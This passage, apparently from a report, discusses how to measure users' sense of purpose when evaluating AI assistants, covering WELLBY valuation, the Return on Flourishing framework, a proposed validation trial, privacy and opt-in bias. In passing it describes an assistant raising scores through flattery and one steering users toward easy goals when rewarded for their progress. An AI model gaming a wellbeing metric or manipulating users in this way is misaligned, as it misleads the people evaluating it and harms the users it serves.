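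The OECD's first guidelines, from 2013, were tentative about eudaimonia, and countries took up the advice unevenly. According to Abdallah and Mahoney, all but four members had asked some version of the core question by 2023, but the wording varied, and only one country was collecting comparable data on hope or self-esteem. The update's definition of eudaimonia includes finding what one does worthwhile, feeling competent and autonomous, and having a sense of growth and self-acceptance. The OECD kept the "worthwhile" question in its shortened core list, but it does not assume that the parts of eudaimonia add up to a total. A company could therefore cite the guidelines to support asking the "worthwhile" question, but not to support a single eudaimonia score.

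Since 2011, the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how worthwhile they feel the things they do in their life are. It publishes the average score and the share of people with low scores (0 to 4). These statistics can show that a region is doing badly, but not which policy or product is responsible.

The British Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lets officials put a price on a subjective score when they compare spending proposals. The Treasury values one WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. It has set no price for feeling that life is worthwhile, so officials can cite a purpose score as supporting evidence in an appraisal but can't convert it to money.

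Converting scores to money turns small errors into large sums. If an assistant raised the life satisfaction of a million people by 0.1 points for a year, the benefit would be 100,000 WELLBYs, or £1.3 billion. If its friendly tone led people to report scores 0.1 points higher without being more satisfied, the calculation would give the same figure. The Treasury's method suits proposals backed by good causal evidence, but it would be reckless to apply it to scores that a company collects inside its own app.

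### Return on Flourishing

One summary score can also hide a loss. *Optimising for Flourishing*, by two researchers at Harvard and one at the consultancy WTW, makes this criticism of the WELLBY and proposes another measure, Return on Flourishing (RoF):

RoF = ΔF / C

ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the resources spent. F is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and meaning and purpose belong to the spiritual part. A project should normally go ahead only if it meets five conditions:

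1. Its total RoF is positive, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time spans.
5. The project does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

In the paper's invented example, a service company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises 15 per cent and errors fall 12 per cent, but workers have less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company could not let the gains cancel out these losses and would have to redesign the jobs. This rule is better than combining gains and losses into a single total.

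The limits on individual dimensions require more precision than the total does. Suppose a company rejects any version whose estimated effect on any of the six dimensions is below −0.05 SD, and tests a harmless version on 2,000 users against 2,000 controls. The version has about a 6 per cent chance of failing on each dimension by chance alone. If the errors are independent, it will fail on at least one dimension about 30 per cent of the time, or somewhat less often if they are correlated. Checking several groups of users separately would produce more false failures.

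The formula's expanded form defines ΔF as flourishing at the end minus flourishing at the start, but the first condition requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. In the trial of the Flourish app, the change from start to end is 0.33 points, while the required comparison gives 0.96. Dividing by cost also favours cheap projects over large ones. A £1,000 project that produces one unit of flourishing has twice the RoF of a £1 million project that produces 500.

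*Optimising for Flourishing* is frank that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and that RoF is not ready to operate autonomously as a reward function. Yet it also proposes that AI systems maximise

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or output and β approaches 1 as AI makes goods abundant. This formula contains none of the five conditions. Because F is a weighted sum, a system that maximised R could give up some of one dimension to gain more of another, which the conditions are meant to prevent. RoF is more promising as a checklist for people who approve projects than as something for a machine to maximise.

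### A study to validate the purpose score

None of these fields has tested whether a purpose questionnaire can distinguish between two versions of an AI assistant. Comparing only the two versions would not settle this, because equal scores could mean either that the versions are equally good or that the questionnaire is too insensitive to detect a difference. The company needs two more groups for which it has good reason to predict the result.

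| Group | People who finish | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12,000 | – |
| Version B | 12,000 | None |
| Version A, with extra flattery for the last two weeks | 1,000 | Mood may rise, but purpose should not |
| Version A, with a course on choosing and pursuing goals | 4,000 | Purpose should rise by about 0.2 SD |

The figure of 12,000 is based on a difference of 0.05 SD in true scores, a reliability of 0.70, a correlation of 0.5 between scores before and after, and the stricter significance level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. If 60 per cent of the volunteers finish, the company must recruit about 48,000 people in all. Paying $25 to each of the 29,000 who finish would cost $725,000, which is little for a company with hundreds of millions of users but too much for most university groups.

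Before the trial, researchers interview a few dozen users about what the questions mean to them. All participants then answer the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. The first round helps measure reliability. The second serves as the baseline, which avoids a bias that the FDA warns can arise when people join a study at an unusually low moment. In the second round, before they know anything about their version, participants also name up to three things they want to do in the coming year.

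The company randomly assigns people to versions of the assistant and tells them that its style may vary, but not which version they have. It keeps the versions fixed and records whether participants use other chatbots. An independent team emails surveys after three, six and twelve months. The surveys include the five presence items, the "worthwhile" question in its official wording, questions on mood, depression, sleep and time with friends, and two short descriptions of imaginary people to rate. Participants report what they have done about their goals, with evidence such as a course enrolment where possible. A friend or relative reports what they have seen, such as whether the participant finishes tasks, rather than guessing how purposeful the participant feels.

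Friends will notice only part of any change. If friends' reports correlate with participants' scores at about 0.39, and friends notice changes in a person as readily as lasting differences between people, a course that raises purpose by 0.2 SD should raise friends' reports by about 0.08 SD. If half of the participants have a friend who answers, the study has roughly an 85 per cent chance of detecting that increase. A difference of 0.05 SD between users of A and users of B would produce a difference of only 0.02 SD in friends' reports, which the study would have about a 20 per cent chance of detecting. If friends' reports showed no difference between the two groups, that would therefore be weak evidence that the groups were the same.

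The company should publish in advance which results would count against the questionnaire:

- The two rounds before the trial correlate at less than 0.70 among people who say that nothing important has changed.
- Two weeks of flattery raise the score about as much as the course does.
- After the course, people do more about their goals and their friends notice, but the score stays the same. The questionnaire is then too insensitive.
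- The score rises after the course, but neither behaviour nor friends' reports change. The course has then probably taught people how to answer.
- Users of B rate the imaginary people differently from users of A, which suggests that B has changed their standards.

If nothing changes in the course group, the course may have failed, and the study would provide little evidence about the questionnaire. A good result would justify using the score to compare these versions among people like the volunteers. The company could then report, for example, that among adults who opted in, three months with B instead of A raised felt purpose by 0.05 SD, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.07. Another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that figure, because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, replications in the social sciences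 typically find effects less than half the original size. Even a successful replication would not justify training on the score, because training would produce versions that neither study had tested.

### Intimate data

In a study like this, researchers ask people about their hopes, sleep and friendships, and ask their friends about them too. Mitchell and colleagues list privacy and surveillance among the main difficulties of long trials. More follow-ups and more measures would improve the statistics but worsen this problem, because they require collecting more intimate data. From that data, a company could learn which users feel their lives lack direction, and those users might be the easiest to sell to or to keep talking.

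The company could avoid questionnaires by having a model estimate each person's sense of purpose from their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates a starting point for research, but warn that without proper validation they are only weak approximations. The estimates are also more intrusive than a survey, because people can skip a survey question but cannot easily stop a model from inferring things from what they have written.

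A better reply is to let people opt in, ask them as little as possible, and have an independent body hold their answers. The company would see only averages, and the assistant would never receive a user's score. This removes much of the danger when the answers are used to monitor a system or compare versions, because neither use needs individual scores. It works less well for training, which has to link answers to conversations.

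Asking users fewer questions makes some harms easier to miss, though, because the questions a company would drop first, about sleep, money and friends, are the ones most likely to reveal a false mission like the Canadian recruiter's. The company could ask a small random subsample of users these questions, but it could then easily miss harm that affects one user in a thousand.

Opting in creates a bias that random assignment can't remove. Suppose that 5 per cent of users volunteer, that B raises their purpose by 0.05 SD, and that it lowers everybody else's by 0.02 SD. The average effect on all users is

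0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × (−0.02) = −0.0165 SD

Even a flawless trial among the volunteers would favour B, although B is worse for users as a whole. This could happen if people who like to reflect on their lives enjoy such surveys and also benefit more from B. Statistical weights can correct for differences in age or country, but not for an unmeasured tendency to reflect.

The company can test for this bias by randomly varying how much it offers users to take part. If B helps people who join for $5 but not the more reluctant people who join only for $50, it probably helps users who never join even less. Some people will refuse any payment, and they may have the most to hide or the least energy to answer. Large payments also make consent less free for people who badly need the money.

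### Whose idea of a good life

A retired gardener who is content to take each day as it comes, with no big aims, would score low on Ryff's purpose subscale, and the score would be accurate. An assistant that tried to raise it would nudge her towards projects she never wanted. The objection is that a company shouldn't decide that her life needs more direction, and it would be just as strong if the questionnaire had no error.

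One reply is to let users choose the aims. In goal attainment scaling, each patient names personal goals, such as being able to work in the garden, and later rates their progress on a standard scale. The FDA discusses this method as a possible measure for drug trials. Similarly, a gardener using an AI assistant might choose to grow better tomatoes, and the company would judge the assistant by whether it helped. This accounts for differences between people much better than a common questionnaire does. It is also more sensitive to change, because nobody's result depends on goals they don't have.

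The FDA points out that patients' goals can change during a trial, that patients may choose goals the treatment can't affect, and that it is hard to say what a treatment improved when everyone had different goals. It therefore wants researchers to give all patients the same standard measures as well. An AI assistant can also influence which goals people choose. If a company rewards it for users' progress towards their goals, it will do best by steering them to easy ones. Recording goals before people meet the assistant prevents this, but also ties them to goals they may rightly outgrow. Measuring progress towards self-chosen goals could also have counted the recruiter's case as a success, since he chose his mission himself and said at the time that he was making excellent progress.

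Another reply is to offer purpose as a mode that users must turn on. This is fair to the gardener, who can leave it off. But people who choose a mode called "purpose" have not agreed to every assumption built into its score, and most will never read the questionnaire behind it. *Optimising for Flourishing* would have the people affected help the company set weights and thresholds. That makes the choice more legitimate, but a majority can have a narrow idea of a good life, and the gardener may well be in the minority.

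The objection is more serious for some uses than for others. A company that trains an assistant to increase users' sense of purpose pushes them all in the same direction, while one that only monitors for a fall in reported purpose leaves people to live as they like until something seems wrong. The second company still has to interpret any fall it finds. Someone who gives up a lifelong attempt to become a concert pianist may report much less purpose for a year and be glad of the decision. If many users did something similar after talking to version B, the company would have to ask them whether B had discouraged them or helped them make a decision they were glad of, because it couldn't tell from their scores.
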